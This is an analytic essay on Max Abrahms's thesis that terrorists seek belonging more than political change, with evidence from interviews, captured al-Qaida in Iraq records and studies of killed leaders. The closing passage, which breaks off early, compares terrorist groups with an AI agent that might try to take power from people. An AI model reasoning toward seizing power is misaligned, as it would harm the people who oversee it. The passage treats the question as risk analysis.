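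Refusing a deal can also serve a group's political goals. Abrahms argues that getting part of what you want is always better than deadlock, so Hamas, which says it values the West Bank and Gaza, should accept them in exchange for peace. But that holds only if the other side delivers. Ehud Barak, the Israeli prime minister who made the offer of January 2001, lost an election by a wide margin early the next month. Suppose a group values the land on offer at 40 and complete victory at 100. If it thinks it has a 25 percent chance of getting the land once it has disarmed, the deal is worth 10. If it also thinks it has a 15 percent chance of complete victory by fighting on, fighting is worth 15, and it should refuse the deal however sincerely it wants the land.

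The figure for unclaimed attacks counts attacks, so a few very active groups can dominate it. If one group carries out 900 attacks and claims none, while nine others carry out ten each and claim them all, 91 percent of the attacks are unclaimed even though nine of the ten groups claim theirs. Abrahms notes that unclaimed attacks were especially common in Iraq, where many militias were fighting at once. Elsewhere a government often knows who is bombing it. Spanish governments, for example, knew what ETA wanted without a claim for each attack.

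ETA wanted an independent Basque country throughout, but Abrahms also cites it as a group whose aims changed, because it fought Franco's dictatorship and then the democracy that replaced it. Action Directe and al-Qaida are much better examples. Al-Qaida's own members complained that its objectives kept changing.

Abrahms's claim that terrorist groups seldom give up violence for politics is weaker. In Jones and Libicki's count, 114 of the 268 groups that ended without splintering had done so. He wrote that no peace process had turned a major terrorist organization into a completely nonviolent party, but the FMLN, which had made peace in 1992, won El Salvador's presidency the year after his article came out. The long-lived groups he names did persist for decades without success, but this is unsurprising because groups that gave up in their first year are too little known to serve as examples.

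He has a good answer to the common explanation that terrorists persist because they misjudge their chances. The political scientist James Fearon showed that after a few years of war, both sides should know roughly how strong and determined the other is. Ignorance therefore can't explain why a group fights on for 30 years. The group might still be waiting for its luck to change, as the rebel leaders do in Bueno de Mesquita's model, and its leaders may expect only prison if they give up.

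The Red Army Faction supports the argument more strongly. According to a case study that Abrahms cites, the end of the Vietnam War "aggravated" its members because they now had to find another cause. The 9/11 Commission reported that in April 1988, when the fighters in Afghanistan learned that the Soviets were going to leave, they decided to stay together while they looked for something else to do. In both cases, the members seem to have decided to stay together before they chose a new cause, although a Marxist could see Vietnam and Palestine as parts of the same struggle, and an Islamist could see Afghanistan and Bosnia the same way.

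Such groups may have started out political and changed. Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a university blog, describes how the Red Brigades in Italy kept fighting long after they had lost public support and their aims had become unreachable. By then, their main purpose was to protect and avenge the group. This is a more modest claim than Abrahms's, because it concerns what happens to members after years underground, not why they went underground.

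### What members and their families say

Abrahms also collected evidence about individuals. Much of it shows that people get into terrorism through someone they know.

The study he cites with the most interviews covered 1,100 members of Turkish terrorist groups. They were ten times as likely to say they had joined because their friends were members as because of the group's ideology. Robert White, who interviewed members of the IRA, found that nearly half were unaware of the discrimination against Catholics in Northern Ireland, a constant theme of the IRA's statements.

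The psychiatrist Marc Sageman compiled biographies of 172 members of al-Qaida and related jihadist groups, mostly from court records, press reports and other published material. He classed 80 percent of them as cultural outcasts, meaning unassimilated first- or second-generation immigrants in countries where most people aren't Muslim. In his account, cliques of friends drifted toward the jihad together, and their bonds grew stronger as their ties to the outside world weakened.

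In 2007, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point analyzed the US military's unclassified summaries on 516 detainees at Guantánamo Bay. It found that knowing a member of al-Qaida was a significantly better predictor of involvement in terrorism than believing in jihad, even when the researchers defined jihad as armed struggle.

The psychologist Ariel Merari and his team interviewed the families of 32 of the 34 Palestinian suicide bombers who had struck before 1998, as well as captured recruiters and attackers who had survived. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, quotes a summary of this work in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. The bombers were mostly unmarried and in their early twenties, but otherwise resembled the surrounding population in schooling, income and personality. Recruiters placed them in cells of three to six people who promised one another they would die. Before an attack,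 each bomber recorded a video testament, which made it very hard to back out.

Studies of former members help explain why people join and stay. Mauricio Florez-Morris studied Colombian guerrillas from three organizations who had remained until their group demobilized as a whole. They said they stayed for companionship, to meet practical needs, and because the group made them feel important, but also because of shared beliefs and a lack of anywhere else to go. Donatella della Porta studied court records and the life stories of former left-wing militants in Italy and found that new members usually followed friends into the underground.

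Abrahms thinks the defeat of the Red Brigades also supports his case. In the early 1980s, the Italian government shortened the sentences of members who informed on their comrades. Trust inside the group broke down, and the police soon dismantled it. He calls this the only clear success of counterterrorism since the late 1960s and says it worked by attacking the bonds between members. But informers also tell the police where people are hiding, which would ruin even a group that cared only about politics.

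Even leaders often had little idea of the society they were fighting for. When someone asked the founder of the Red Army Faction to describe it, he replied, "That is not our concern." The leader of Shining Path said his movement hadn't studied the matter enough. But revolutionaries can be sure whom they want to overthrow and still be vague about what comes next.

### Captured, retired or dead

The people in these studies aren't a random sample of terrorists. Many were in prison, and prisoners have reason to say they followed their friends, because that makes them sound less dangerous than believing in the cause would. Others had retired, and someone who has left a failed movement may prefer to remember the friendships rather than the political goals. Families of dead bombers may have known little about their sons' last months. Florez-Morris studied only people who stayed to the end, so he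 would have missed anyone who quit because the group had stopped being political.

The samples are also small for the conclusions Abrahms wants to draw. Sageman's 172 men come from a single movement and include those who attracted enough attention for journalists or prosecutors to write about them. Abrahms acknowledges that causes are hard to establish because the field has little reliable data and few representative samples or controlled studies.

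A more serious problem is that almost nobody studied similar people who didn't join. Gwern quotes a RAND report on Saudi men suspected of violence, 26 percent of whom came from polygamous households. The Saudi authorities linked too little attention at home to trouble later in life. But polygamous households have more children than others. If one household in ten is polygamous and such households have two and a half times as many children, then 22 percent of all children grow up in one, which is close to the suspects' 26 percent.

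The same goes for being young, single and out of work, which describes millions of men who never join a terrorist group. Merari's findings count against Abrahms's claim that terrorist groups appeal mainly to the socially alienated, because the bombers Merari studied were not unusually likely to be friendless, fatherless or jobless. Many of the jihadists in Sageman's sample were married, which also fits the claim poorly. People can form intense bonds inside a group without having been lonely before they joined.

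Few people have a friend in a terrorist group, so having one probably distinguishes those who join from other people. But this is better evidence of how people join than of why. An underground organization has to recruit through friends and relatives, because a stranger might be a police informer. Researchers would record the same family tie for a devoted nationalist who could only find the underground through his cousin and for a man who joined only to be with his cousin.

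The Guantánamo study has two further problems. First, the files recorded the military's reasons for holding each man. A link to al-Qaida was one of the main reasons, so officials had a strong incentive to record it, while belief is harder to document. Second, if nearly all of the detainees sympathized with jihad to some degree, sympathy couldn't distinguish one from another, even if nobody without it would have gone to Afghanistan. Abrahms is right that political grievance can't explain why so few aggrieved people become terrorists. Friendship may explain which aggrieved people do, but grievance may still be necessary.

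### The 2009 exchange

Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, welcomed Abrahms's review of the strategic model's shortcomings but said that he "overreaches" in rejecting it. They argued that a strategic account can explain each of the seven terrorist habits he listed if it includes what goes on inside a group, particularly between its leaders and its constituents. Hillel Frisch, an Israeli political scientist, and Paul Staniland, then at MIT, wrote separate responses, and Abrahms replied in the same exchange.

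The distinction between leaders and followers answers much of the interview evidence. Write $\Delta$ for the amount by which one more person raises a group's chance of victory and $B$ for how much that person values victory. Let $s$ be the value of belonging and $c$ the cost of joining, including the risk of death or prison. The person joins if

$$\Delta B + s > c$$

Suppose that victory is worth 10,000 to a young man, that the drawbacks of joining amount to 100, and that one extra recruit raises the group's chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points. His contribution to victory is then worth 2 to him, so he won't join unless belonging is worth more than 98, even though he values victory at a hundred times the drawbacks of joining. If belonging is worth 99, he joins, and he can truthfully tell an interviewer that he did so because of his friends. But without any interest in the cause he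 would have stayed at home, because belonging alone falls 1 short of the drawbacks.

But if a leader's decisions raise the chance of victory by 5 percentage points, the contribution is worth 500, which is reason enough to take part without comradeship. A group can therefore have leaders with political motives and followers who join for belonging. Abrahms's evidence is mostly about followers, while the strategic model is mostly about the people who choose the tactics.

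Leaders depend on constituents for money, shelter and recruits, and a leader who accepts half of what the movement wants may lose those supporters to a rival who promises all of it. Refusing a compromise, attacking competitors and adopting a newly popular cause can therefore all be ways of keeping a following. Leaders need a following whether they want a state, personal power or just the group's survival, so these motives are difficult to tell apart from the outside. The best evidence would be what leaders do when a deal offers them real power, and the leaders of RENAMO and the FMLN accepted such deals.

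Terrorist leaders cite political motives in public. ProSocial World's *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (2023) quotes the leader of the Tamil Tigers as saying that Tamils had voiced their grievances for three decades and nobody had listened. Leaders want to look like statesmen, just as prisoners want to look like followers, so neither group's account is reliable alone.

After the exchange, Abrahms still held in a 2010 book review that social factors "tend to trump political ones" in making terrorists and in ending their careers. But by 2015, in a piece for Political Violence at a Glance, he was explaining attacks on civilians by weak leadership, arguing that members were more likely to attack the population the farther they were from their commanders. That is fairly close to his critics' earlier point about looking inside the group.

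### Soldiers also fight for their friends

Members' motives don't decide what an organization can achieve, as armies show. In 1948, the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz published a study, based on prisoner interviews and captured documents, of why German soldiers kept fighting late in the Second World War, long after defeat had become likely. They found that most soldiers cared little about politics. A man kept fighting as long as his squad or platoon held together and gave him affection and respect, and Allied leaflets attacking Nazi ideology had little effect. A minority of convinced Nazis, concentrated among the junior officers and sergeants, helped keep the units intact.

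The German government chose to invade its neighbors in the Second World War, and its soldiers' loyalty to one another made them better at fighting. That loyalty doesn't show that Germany went to war for companionship. Germany lost, but American infantrymen, who were on the winning side, also told researchers that they fought partly so as not to let their comrades down.

The Wehrmacht study has weaknesses much like those in the research on terrorists. Prisoners of the Allies had good reason to play down any enthusiasm for Hitler. If they understated their convictions, captured terrorists may have done so too. The historian Omer Bartov later argued that losses on the Eastern Front were so heavy that most small groups of comrades didn't last long, yet the army went on fighting. He gave much more weight to Nazi belief and brutal discipline.

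Abrahms anticipated the comparison with armies. In a footnote, he says that armies build comradeship to fight better and, unlike terrorist groups, don't regularly sacrifice their political goals for it. That distinction is reasonable, but if both soldiers and terrorists fight for their friends, interviews about friendship can't show that terrorist groups lack political aims. The argument then has to rest on how the groups behave, specifically the seven habits, and only some of those are convincing evidence.

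The organizational theory that Abrahms used supports the same objection. He took it from Chester Barnard, who wrote in 1938 that people join an organization for personal rewards that have little to do with its official purpose, and that the most important of these is a sense of communion with others. Barnard ran a telephone company. His operators presumably came to work for wages and companionship rather than out of an interest in the phone service, but they still connected calls because managers had arranged the rewards so that they did what the firm needed.

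A terrorist group has more trouble controlling its members than an army or a telephone company does. Its leaders are in hiding and can't easily supervise anyone. Members choose to join and can often defect to a rival, and no government above the group can order it to stop. The desire for belonging is therefore more likely to override the group's aims when its leaders are weak. A group with firm control over its members could have just as much comradeship and still pursue its aims consistently. But comradeship could still harm such a group's cause. In the German case, loyalty to comrades kept men fighting after the war was lost, which was useful to their leaders but not to Germany.

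### Devotion to a group and its values

Abrahms treats companionship as a benefit that members get from the group. This does not explain suicide attacks well, because attackers who die can no longer enjoy that benefit. Later researchers have studied a stronger kind of attachment, in which people are willing to die for fellow members.

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 war against Muammar Gaddafi. They measured identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group that resembles a family bond. Front-line fighters felt as close to their battalions as to their own families, while men in support roles felt closer to their families. Libyans who favored the revolution but hadn't joined a battalion felt much less bonded to the fighters.

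Most of the studies Abrahms cites lack a comparison like that last one, though it doesn't show whether shared danger created the bonds or people who bond easily volunteered for the front. These men were as attached to one another as any terrorists, and their side overthrew the government within the year. It had help from NATO aircraft, so the Libyan war doesn't show that bonded groups usually win, but the bonds don't seem to have hindered the rebels.

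Scott Atran, another anthropologist, has emphasized values as well as groups. He and his colleagues interviewed fighters on the front lines in Iraq, including Kurds who were fighting ISIS, and ran larger online surveys in Spain. The people most willing to make sacrifices felt fused with a group and also held values they refused to trade for anything material. Some said they would put those values before their own families. Atran sees comradeship and belief as reinforcing each other, while Abrahms mostly treats belief as something members pick up after joining.

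Values like these offer another explanation for groups that reject reasonable offers. In surveys published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Atran and others asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something they considered sacred. Adding money to the deal made them angrier and more opposed to it, but they softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. People who respond this way are pursuing a political aim, not using politics as an excuse to see friends, and they hold that aim so firmly that ordinary bargaining makes them less willing to compromise.

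Whether members want company or are devoted to a cause makes a large difference to how coherent a group's aims are. A member who only wants company will accept any cause that keeps the group together, as members of the Red Army Faction seem to have done. A devoted member sticks to one aim even at great personal sacrifice. Both would reject a compromise, so a refusal to compromise can't show which kind of member a group has. A sudden change of cause would be evidence that members want company, and a refusal to switch causes when the group is dying would be evidence of devotion.

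### The popular version

Abrahms's thesis reached many more readers through two writers outside political science. One of them, Bruce Schneier, summarized it in 2008 in "The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists" on his blog, Schneier on Security. He compared terrorist groups to inner-city gangs and concluded that terrorists aren't ineffective but "have a different goal." He cited several September 11 hijackers who had planned to fight in Chechnya but lacked the right papers, so they attacked the United States instead.

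A reader who had grown up in Britain during the conflict in Northern Ireland offered the IRA as a counterexample. It had attacked soldiers and politicians as well as civilians, and it rarely hid its responsibility. It had a political wing, kept the same central aim for decades, compromised in negotiations and then largely disbanded. This is only one group, described from memory, but it lacked most of the seven habits, and Abrahms himself uses the IRA as evidence that people join terrorist groups for social belonging. It seems that people could join the IRA for that reason even though the organization had a consistent political goal.

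Gwern goes further in his essay, writing that terrorism is only about socializing and status, not politics. He also argues that attacks are cheap. Al-Qaida said that the September 11 attacks cost it about $500,000 and that a 2010 plot to hide bombs in printers on cargo planes cost $4,200. Since the United States also has so many targets, he concludes that groups claiming to hate it attack so seldom because they don't much want to.

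However, attacks can be hard even when the materials are cheap, because they require a competent person who is willing to die or go to prison and whom the police haven't noticed. Such people are scarce, and Gwern observes that there are far fewer terrorists than one might expect. This shortage would make attacks rare even if every existing member cared only about politics. A small team also risks being caught each time it acts, so a group that attacks rarely may be protecting its ability to attack later.

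His essay collects useful material, but it presents the hypothesis as settled, whereas Abrahms offered it as the better supported of two. Some of the evidence in the essay also doesn't fit the hypothesis, such as Merari's well-adjusted bombers and the shared beliefs that Florez-Morris heard about in Colombia.

### A tactic that fails and groups that keep using it

In 2006, Abrahms blamed terrorist groups' failure on the tactic itself. Two years later, he tried to explain why people keep using a tactic that doesn't work. Both claims can be true because the first is about how governments respond and the second is about what members want. On this combined account, terrorism survives because its users get something other than concessions. The editors' summary in Cato Unbound's *Will the Real Straw Man Please Stand Up?* (2010) also moves from political failure to a search for other motives.

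Terrorists who fail to get political change could still want it and be wrong about how to get it. Inferring from their failure that they don't want it means judging their aims by the effects of their actions. This is correspondent inference, which Abrahms himself called a common error in his essay for Cato Unbound. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, Osama bin Laden took heart from the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, where guerrillas had fought soldiers, and expected attacks on American civilians to work in the same way. In 2012, Abrahms and Karolina Lula published *Why Terrorists Overestimate the Odds of Victory* in the journal Perspectives on Terrorism, and people who overestimate those odds must care at least a little about winning.

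The 2008 thesis also weakens the 2006 one. Break a group's chance of a negotiated success into the chance $g$ that the government makes a worthwhile offer and the chance $a$ that the group accepts it, so that

$$\text{success} = g \times a$$

Abrahms found that terrorist groups achieved 7 percent of their objectives. If groups accept 90 percent of worthwhile offers, governments must make such offers only about 8 percent of the time, and the tactic could well be to blame. If groups accept just 20 percent, as they might if they wanted the struggle to continue, governments must make worthwhile offers 35 percent of the time. Getting that many offers would be a respectable record for a weak opponent, and the failures would come from the groups' refusals. The 7 percent figure is consistent with both explanations, and nobody has a complete list of the offers that terrorist groups turned down.

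A group's refusal to compromise also affects how the government's side responds. In the 2006 account, the public misreads a group with limited aims. But if most groups do reject every reasonable compromise, the public is right to doubt that a concession would end the violence, and it might doubt this even of a group that attacked only soldiers. A reputation for refusing deals would then explain some of the harm to a group's cause that Abrahms attributed to the killing of civilians. Abrahms (2011) argued that governments resist concessions more as the violence rises. This fits his original theory, but a record of attacks alone can't show whether governments are reacting to the deaths or to a group that won't settle.

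His later hostage experiment separates the two better than the historical record can, because the group was invented and readers had no history of broken talks or shifting aims to hold against it. They still inferred extreme aims from the killings. That part of the harm doesn't depend on the attackers wanting friendship and having no interest in winning, so a group that consistently pursued a limited aim would presumably suffer it too.

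## Internal documents and the loss of leaders

A group can want a limited political change and fail to get it because its members don't do what its leaders decide. According to the actor explanation, bad organization is one of the traits behind terrorism's poor record. Papers that soldiers and police have seized from several groups show how their leaders tried to keep control.

### The price of keeping control

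In the late 1990s Abu Hafs al-Masri, al-Qaida's military commander, wrote to an explosives expert called Abu Khabab to rebuke him for six errors. One concerned 75,000 rupees Abu Khabab had received to take his family to Egypt. He had booked tickets for 40,000, kept the difference and not given the voucher to the accountant.

Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, ask why a secret organization would keep written records when police might find them. In November 1986 French police found a large cache of ETA's papers in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of damaging raids. A year later the French caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

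Shapiro argues in *The terrorist's dilemma* that every covert group faces a trade-off between control and secrecy. Members want different things, and some steal, disobey or kill more people than their leaders think wise. Leaders can limit this with expense reports, frequent messages and lists of members, but each gives the police something to find. Otherwise, leaders have to put up with waste and disobedience.

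In this invented example, the last two columns show the share of effort that isn't wasted multiplied by the group's chance of surviving the year.

| Control over members | Effort wasted | Chance that weak police destroy the group | Chance that capable police do | Result with weak police | Result with capable police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2% | 10% | 59 | 54 |
| Weekly messages | 20% | 5% | 40% | 76 | 48 |
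| Full accounts and lists | 10% | 10% | 70% | 81 | 27 |

The leader should keep full accounts when the police are weak, but he does best with no controls when they are capable, even though he then loses 40 percent of the group's effort. A disorderly group may therefore have a competent leader facing a strong state.

This makes it hard to say whether bad organization comes from the group or from the tactic. A group that bombs civilians in a well-policed country has to hide, and hiding weakens its control over its members. Shapiro, who reviews the research for the *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* edited by Forest (2012), suggests that problems of control may make it hard for any covert organization to use violence effectively, and may hurt terrorism more than other kinds of opposition. If he is right, a well-run group that took up terrorism would become less well run.

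### Why leaders keep unreliable members

Shapiro and Siegel give three reasons for terrorist leaders to accept the risk of keeping records. First, luck plays a large part in any attack, so leaders can't easily tell from one failure whether the operative was at fault. Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport in 1999, might have got past the US border agents if he hadn't caught malaria in Afghanistan, which left him sweating and fumbling. Second, few people are willing to become terrorists, so leaders can't dismiss everyone who disappoints them. Third, leaders are often killed or captured, and without records their successors don't know who has misbehaved.

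Their mathematical model has one leader and two middlemen, one more reliable than the other. The leader gives a middleman money for an attack, and the middleman decides how much of it to keep. If the supply of middlemen were endless, the leader would replace anyone whose attack failed, but because there are only two, the more reliable one knows that the leader will soon want him back.

Suppose the better man can steal $300, which cuts the attack's chance of success from 60 to 30 percent, and that each job is worth $200 to him. If the leader drops him for $n$ jobs after every failure, stealing raises his chance of being dropped by 30 percentage points and costs him roughly $0.3 \times 200n$, or $60n$ dollars. He is better off being honest only if $n$ is more than five. To deter theft, the leader therefore has to use a man he knows to be worse for at least six jobs after each failure, and the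 threat works only if both sides remember what happened. So a group may be full of poor operatives even if its leaders are good judges of people.

To see how common these problems are, Shapiro and Siegel read all 90 memoirs they could find by members of terrorist groups about their activities, going back to the 1880s. Fifty-seven described serious trouble with disagreement or discipline. The Movement of the 2nd of June, a small West German group, robbed several banks in 1975 and then split over how to spend the money. Sixty-five memoirs described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned record keeping that could have helped the police. Memoirists probably leave out dull paperwork, so 25 is likely an undercount.

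The memoirs don't show that these problems explain failure, though, because they come from groups that won as well as groups that lost. The Irgun, whose campaign is one of terrorism's best-known successes, tracked in detail the weapons it got from Jewish soldiers in the British army. Disorder could explain the record of defeats only if the losers were more disorderly than the winners, and nobody has measured that.

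### Al-Qaida's accounts in Iraq

The most detailed records come from al-Qaida in Iraq, which fought American and Iraqi forces and also killed many Iraqi civilians. In RAND's *An Economic Analysis of the Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq*, Bahney, Shatz and colleagues (2010) studied nine captured documents on the group's administration of Anbar province in 2005 and 2006. They found that, on average, there was one more attack for every additional $2,700 that provincial administrators sent to local units.

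The materials for an attack cost far less than $2,700. Most of the money went to running the organization, including salaries, safe houses, transport, and payments to the families of dead or imprisoned members. Gwern argues that groups which rarely attack must not want to, because attacks are cheap, but this leaves out these costs. However, the $2,700 figure is based on a correlation. Administrators may have sent more money to places where they already expected more fighting, and the count of attacks isn't limited to those on civilians.

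The group paid a member's household about $1,331 a year, compared with $6,177 for an average household in the province, and members were nearly 50 times as likely to die violently in a given year. Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of the Islamic State*, think the group set wages low to attract believers and put off opportunists. Low pay can thus replace some monitoring, and it leaves no paper trail. But Shapiro and Siegel point out that the most eager recruits may want more violence than is good for the cause.

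The group's leaders worried about this. In December 2004 they published the names of men who had taken part in "mugging and looting" and disowned them. Shapiro and Siegel also studied 109 papers that coalition forces captured in 2007 near Sinjar, on the Syrian border. Anyone who received money had to sign for it, then sign again to show how he had spent it. A memo required local leaders to send in weekly reports on a flash drive and, because of the security risk, to keep no copies. The controls became stricter over time. A report from late 2006 covers two months and groups spending into broad categories, while one from February 2007 covers fifteen days and lists every payment.

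Johnston and colleagues studied more than 140 documents covering 2005 to 2010. They found that the group had a central management and tried to copy its departments in each province and district. It gave suicide missions mostly to foreigners and kept intelligence work for Iraqis, who knew the area. But in 2008, about 30 percent of its districts lacked the administrators they were supposed to have.

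The group suffered a severe defeat after 2006 despite being this well organized. Bahney and colleagues believe that its growing use of threats to raise money helped turn influential tribes against it. That supports the view that violence against civilians backfires, although American reinforcements and payments to the tribes also played a part. Once American troops could raid its territory, they learned from its files who its members were and where its money came from. But enough of the organization survived for its successor to capture Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014.

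Captured papers give a biased picture of terrorist groups in general, since a group that runs on spoken orders leaves little to capture. Shapiro and Siegel acknowledge that even among groups that write things down, the documents may come from unusually fussy administrators. The documents are good evidence that some terrorist groups were well organized, but they can't show how many were.

### Groups whose leaders lack control

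If leaders often want less violence than their followers do, groups with weak leaders should kill more civilians. Abrahms and Potter tested this in three ways in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015).

Abrahms and Potter found that militant organizations in the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked centralized leadership. In a talk on an earlier version, *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, Stam and Potter (2013) put the sample at over a hundred organizations. Abrahms and Potter also studied American drone strikes in the tribal regions along the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. After strikes weakened a group's leadership, its violence became much less selective. Their third case was the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, which in their account turned to terrorism during the second intifada because pressure on the leaders left junior members free to attack civilians.

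In an article for Political Violence at a Glance, Abrahms gives several reasons why junior members would want to attack civilians. They may hope that an atrocity will win them promotion, they have fewer resources and so choose easier targets, and they have less experience of how indiscriminate violence can go wrong. His example of an ambitious junior member is "Jihadi John," who beheaded hostages on video for the Islamic State. One reader replied that experienced leaders had probably ordered the killings. Another thought that anyone who committed atrocities against the leaders' wishes would be more likely to die than to be promoted.

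The comparison between groups can't establish whether decentralization or attacks on civilians came first, since a government may respond to such attacks by hunting down the leaders, which leaves the group decentralized. The drone strikes are better evidence on this point, but a strike can also kill the people who know how to attack a guarded base. The survivors might then bomb markets because they lack the skill to attack guarded targets, even if their new leader firmly controls them.

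In 2008, Abrahms had used al-Aqsa's attacks in the same uprising as an example of terrorists refusing compromise, but in 2015 he and Potter blamed the attacks on junior members whom the leaders couldn't restrain. Both accounts could be true of different people in the group, but if the 2015 account is right, the attacks are poor evidence of what the organization wanted.

Polo and González's data on rebels offer only modest support for Abrahms and Potter's theory. They found a link between central leadership and less terrorism, but it was weaker for attacks on private citizens, where the theory should apply most clearly.

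### What happens when leaders die

Governments have killed many terrorist leaders, and the results are evidence of how much leaders matter. Jenna Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* notes that the United States made killing leaders its first priority for action in its 2006 counterterrorism strategy. Theorists disagree about the effect on attacks. If a group acts as a single unit, losing its leader should reduce its capacity to attack. If the leader has been trying to restrain his followers, his death could lead to more attacks.

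Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, calls the record of targeting leaders mixed, with a failure for every success. Optimists cite the PKK (a Kurdish group in Turkey), Action Directe and the Red Army Faction, which collapsed or became less violent after losing leaders. Jordan, a pessimist, argues that groups with a bureaucracy and popular support usually survive. Johnston and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Islamic State, whose records show that it had many people ready to replace lost leaders, and they recommend removing whole layers of managers at once. Paperwork can therefore help a group outlive its leaders, even though it also exposes the group to raids.

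Lists of cases can't settle the argument, because governments choose whom to target and when. They may kill leaders mostly in groups that are already collapsing, or mostly in the most dangerous ones. Patrick Johnston avoided this problem in 2012 by comparing successful and failed attempts to kill insurgent leaders, as Jones and Olken had done for heads of state. According to Shapiro's review, violence fell after the successful attempts. Shapiro considered this the only cross-country study to have tested the effect convincingly.

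*Leadership matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) used the same kind of comparison to study whom groups attack. In both the Afghanistan-Pakistan region and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, groups shifted their attacks from soldiers to civilians more after a successful strike on a leader than after a failed one. This comparison addresses one objection to the earlier drone study, that revenge could explain the results, because a failed strike also gives a group a reason for revenge.

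These results needn't conflict with Johnston's. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a year, 30 of them on civilians. After its leader is killed, it carries out 70, 35 of them on civilians. Total attacks have fallen by 30 percent, but attacks on civilians have risen. Whether the killing worked depends on which number the government cares about. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022), in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, find that losing a leader can also break up a group's alliances with other militants.

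### Terrorism as a symptom

Together, the studies of killed leaders suggest that some of the evidence that terrorism fails has cause and effect backwards. If losing a leader makes a group more likely both to attack civilians and to lose, then groups that attack civilians will lose more often even if the attacks don't affect the outcome.

Suppose 200 groups are fighting governments and half lose their leaders. Whatever tactic they use, 20 percent of the groups that keep their leaders succeed, compared with 5 percent of those that lose them.

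| | Kept their leader | Lost their leader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack civilians | 20 groups, 4 succeed | 60 groups, 3 succeed | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| Don't attack civilians | 80 groups, 16 succeed | 40 groups, 2 succeed | 18 of 120 (15%) |

Someone who compared only the totals would think that attacking civilians cut a group's chances by about 40 percent. This could explain part of the gap Fortna found, but explaining all of it would take a much stronger link than the tendency Abrahms and Potter report.

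Even if disorder within a group causes both its attacks on civilians and its failure, the attacks can further damage its cause. In the hostage experiment, killing hardened readers' opinion against a group they knew nothing else about. People who see a bus explode usually can't tell whether the group's leaders ordered it. The leaders of al-Qaida in Iraq believed that undisciplined violence was damaging their cause, and they had better information than most outsiders.

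### Attacks that leaders ordered

Much terrorism happens without any failure of control. In his review, Shapiro calls the September 11 attacks the most obvious example of a deliberate decision that defeated its own purpose. Al-Qaida's leaders chose the targets and paid for the operation during the same period that Abu Hafs was complaining about plane tickets. A group can evidently have poor control over its travel spending and still carry out a complicated attack on its leaders' orders.

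In 1978 ETA announced that it would start attacking across Spain to wear down the government. According to Shapiro, Gary LaFree and colleagues found that its attacks did spread out after the announcement. Hamas's leaders publicly defended blowing up buses and markets as the only language Israel understood. The Tamil Tigers had a reputation for strict obedience, and they bombed civilians for years.

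Tight control may even make a group deadlier. Eli Berman and David Laitin studied religious groups that provide services to their members, such as mutual aid. These groups are good at preventing defections because an informer loses his place in a network his family depends on. They killed more people and hit more valuable targets than other groups. By their account, a disorganized group would often fail to carry out an attack.

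It isn't always clear who the leader is. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaida's second-in-command, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who ran the Iraqi branch, to question his attacks on ordinary Shiites and his videos of beheadings. Within al-Qaida as a whole, Zarqawi was a subordinate out of control. But within Iraq he was the leader, and attacking Shiites was his policy. Weak control explains why al-Qaida couldn't stop the attacks, but not why Zarqawi wanted them.

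Given these cases, weak leadership is only one of several causes of terrorism. Disciplined groups that chose terrorism are also a better test of whether the tactic itself makes groups fail than groups that drifted into it. Al-Qaida, ETA and the Tigers did not get what they demanded. But each faced a much stronger state, and a fair test would compare them with equally disciplined groups that attacked only soldiers.

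### Why leaders expect to win

If leaders chose terrorism and wanted political results, they must have thought it would work. Abrahms and Lula argue that they overestimated their chances because they drew the wrong lesson from guerrilla wars. Between the Second World War and 1968, movements in Africa, Asia and the Middle East won independence from much stronger powers, mostly by fighting soldiers. Che Guevara's manual on guerrilla warfare warned that terrorism could turn people against a revolution. In the decade after 1968, the number of terrorist groups worldwide grew from 10 to 55, and many of the new groups modeled themselves on those movements but attacked civilians.

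Abrahms and Lula examined 98 of Osama bin Laden's interviews, letters and religious rulings from 1994 to 2004, some public and some private. Whenever he cited an earlier campaign by a nonstate group as a reason to expect victory, they recorded whom that group had attacked. All 65 campaigns he invoked had targeted troops. He mentioned Afghanistan, Lebanon and Somalia most often.

The count shows where bin Laden found encouragement, but it is weaker evidence that he confused two kinds of war. Few groups have won by attacking civilians, so anyone looking for examples of the weak beating the strong would cite guerrillas. He also said that he made no distinction between civilians and people in uniform, so he may have considered the difference and dismissed it. And a leader who needs recruits will talk about victories whatever he privately expects, although the count includes private letters, which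 reduces that worry.

Leaders who take up terrorism could also be overoptimistic because pessimists don't take it up. Suppose 100 leaders with a grievance each estimate the chance that terrorism would succeed. The true chance is 5 percent, and their estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 10 percent, so they are right on average. If leaders take up terrorism only when their estimate is above 8 percent, 20 of them will do so, with an average estimate of 9 percent, almost double the true chance. This would happen even if none of them had drawn a mistaken analogy.

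Abrahms and Lula's analogy and this selection effect could easily work together, since a leader who has just watched a superpower leave Afghanistan is more likely to be among the optimists. Both explain why groups take up terrorism better than why some continue for decades, because a leader whose attacks have achieved nothing for twenty years has had time to lower his estimate of their chances of success.

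## What terrorist groups can tell us about a capable AI agent

Some researchers worry that an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision, could one day try to take power from people. Terrorist groups have tried to force political change by killing people, usually against much stronger opponents, and have mostly failed. Their record can look reassuring about AI, by the following argument:

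1. Groups able to kill many people have rarely gained power.
2. An AI agent with similar means would be in a similar position.
3. So the AI agent would rarely gain power.

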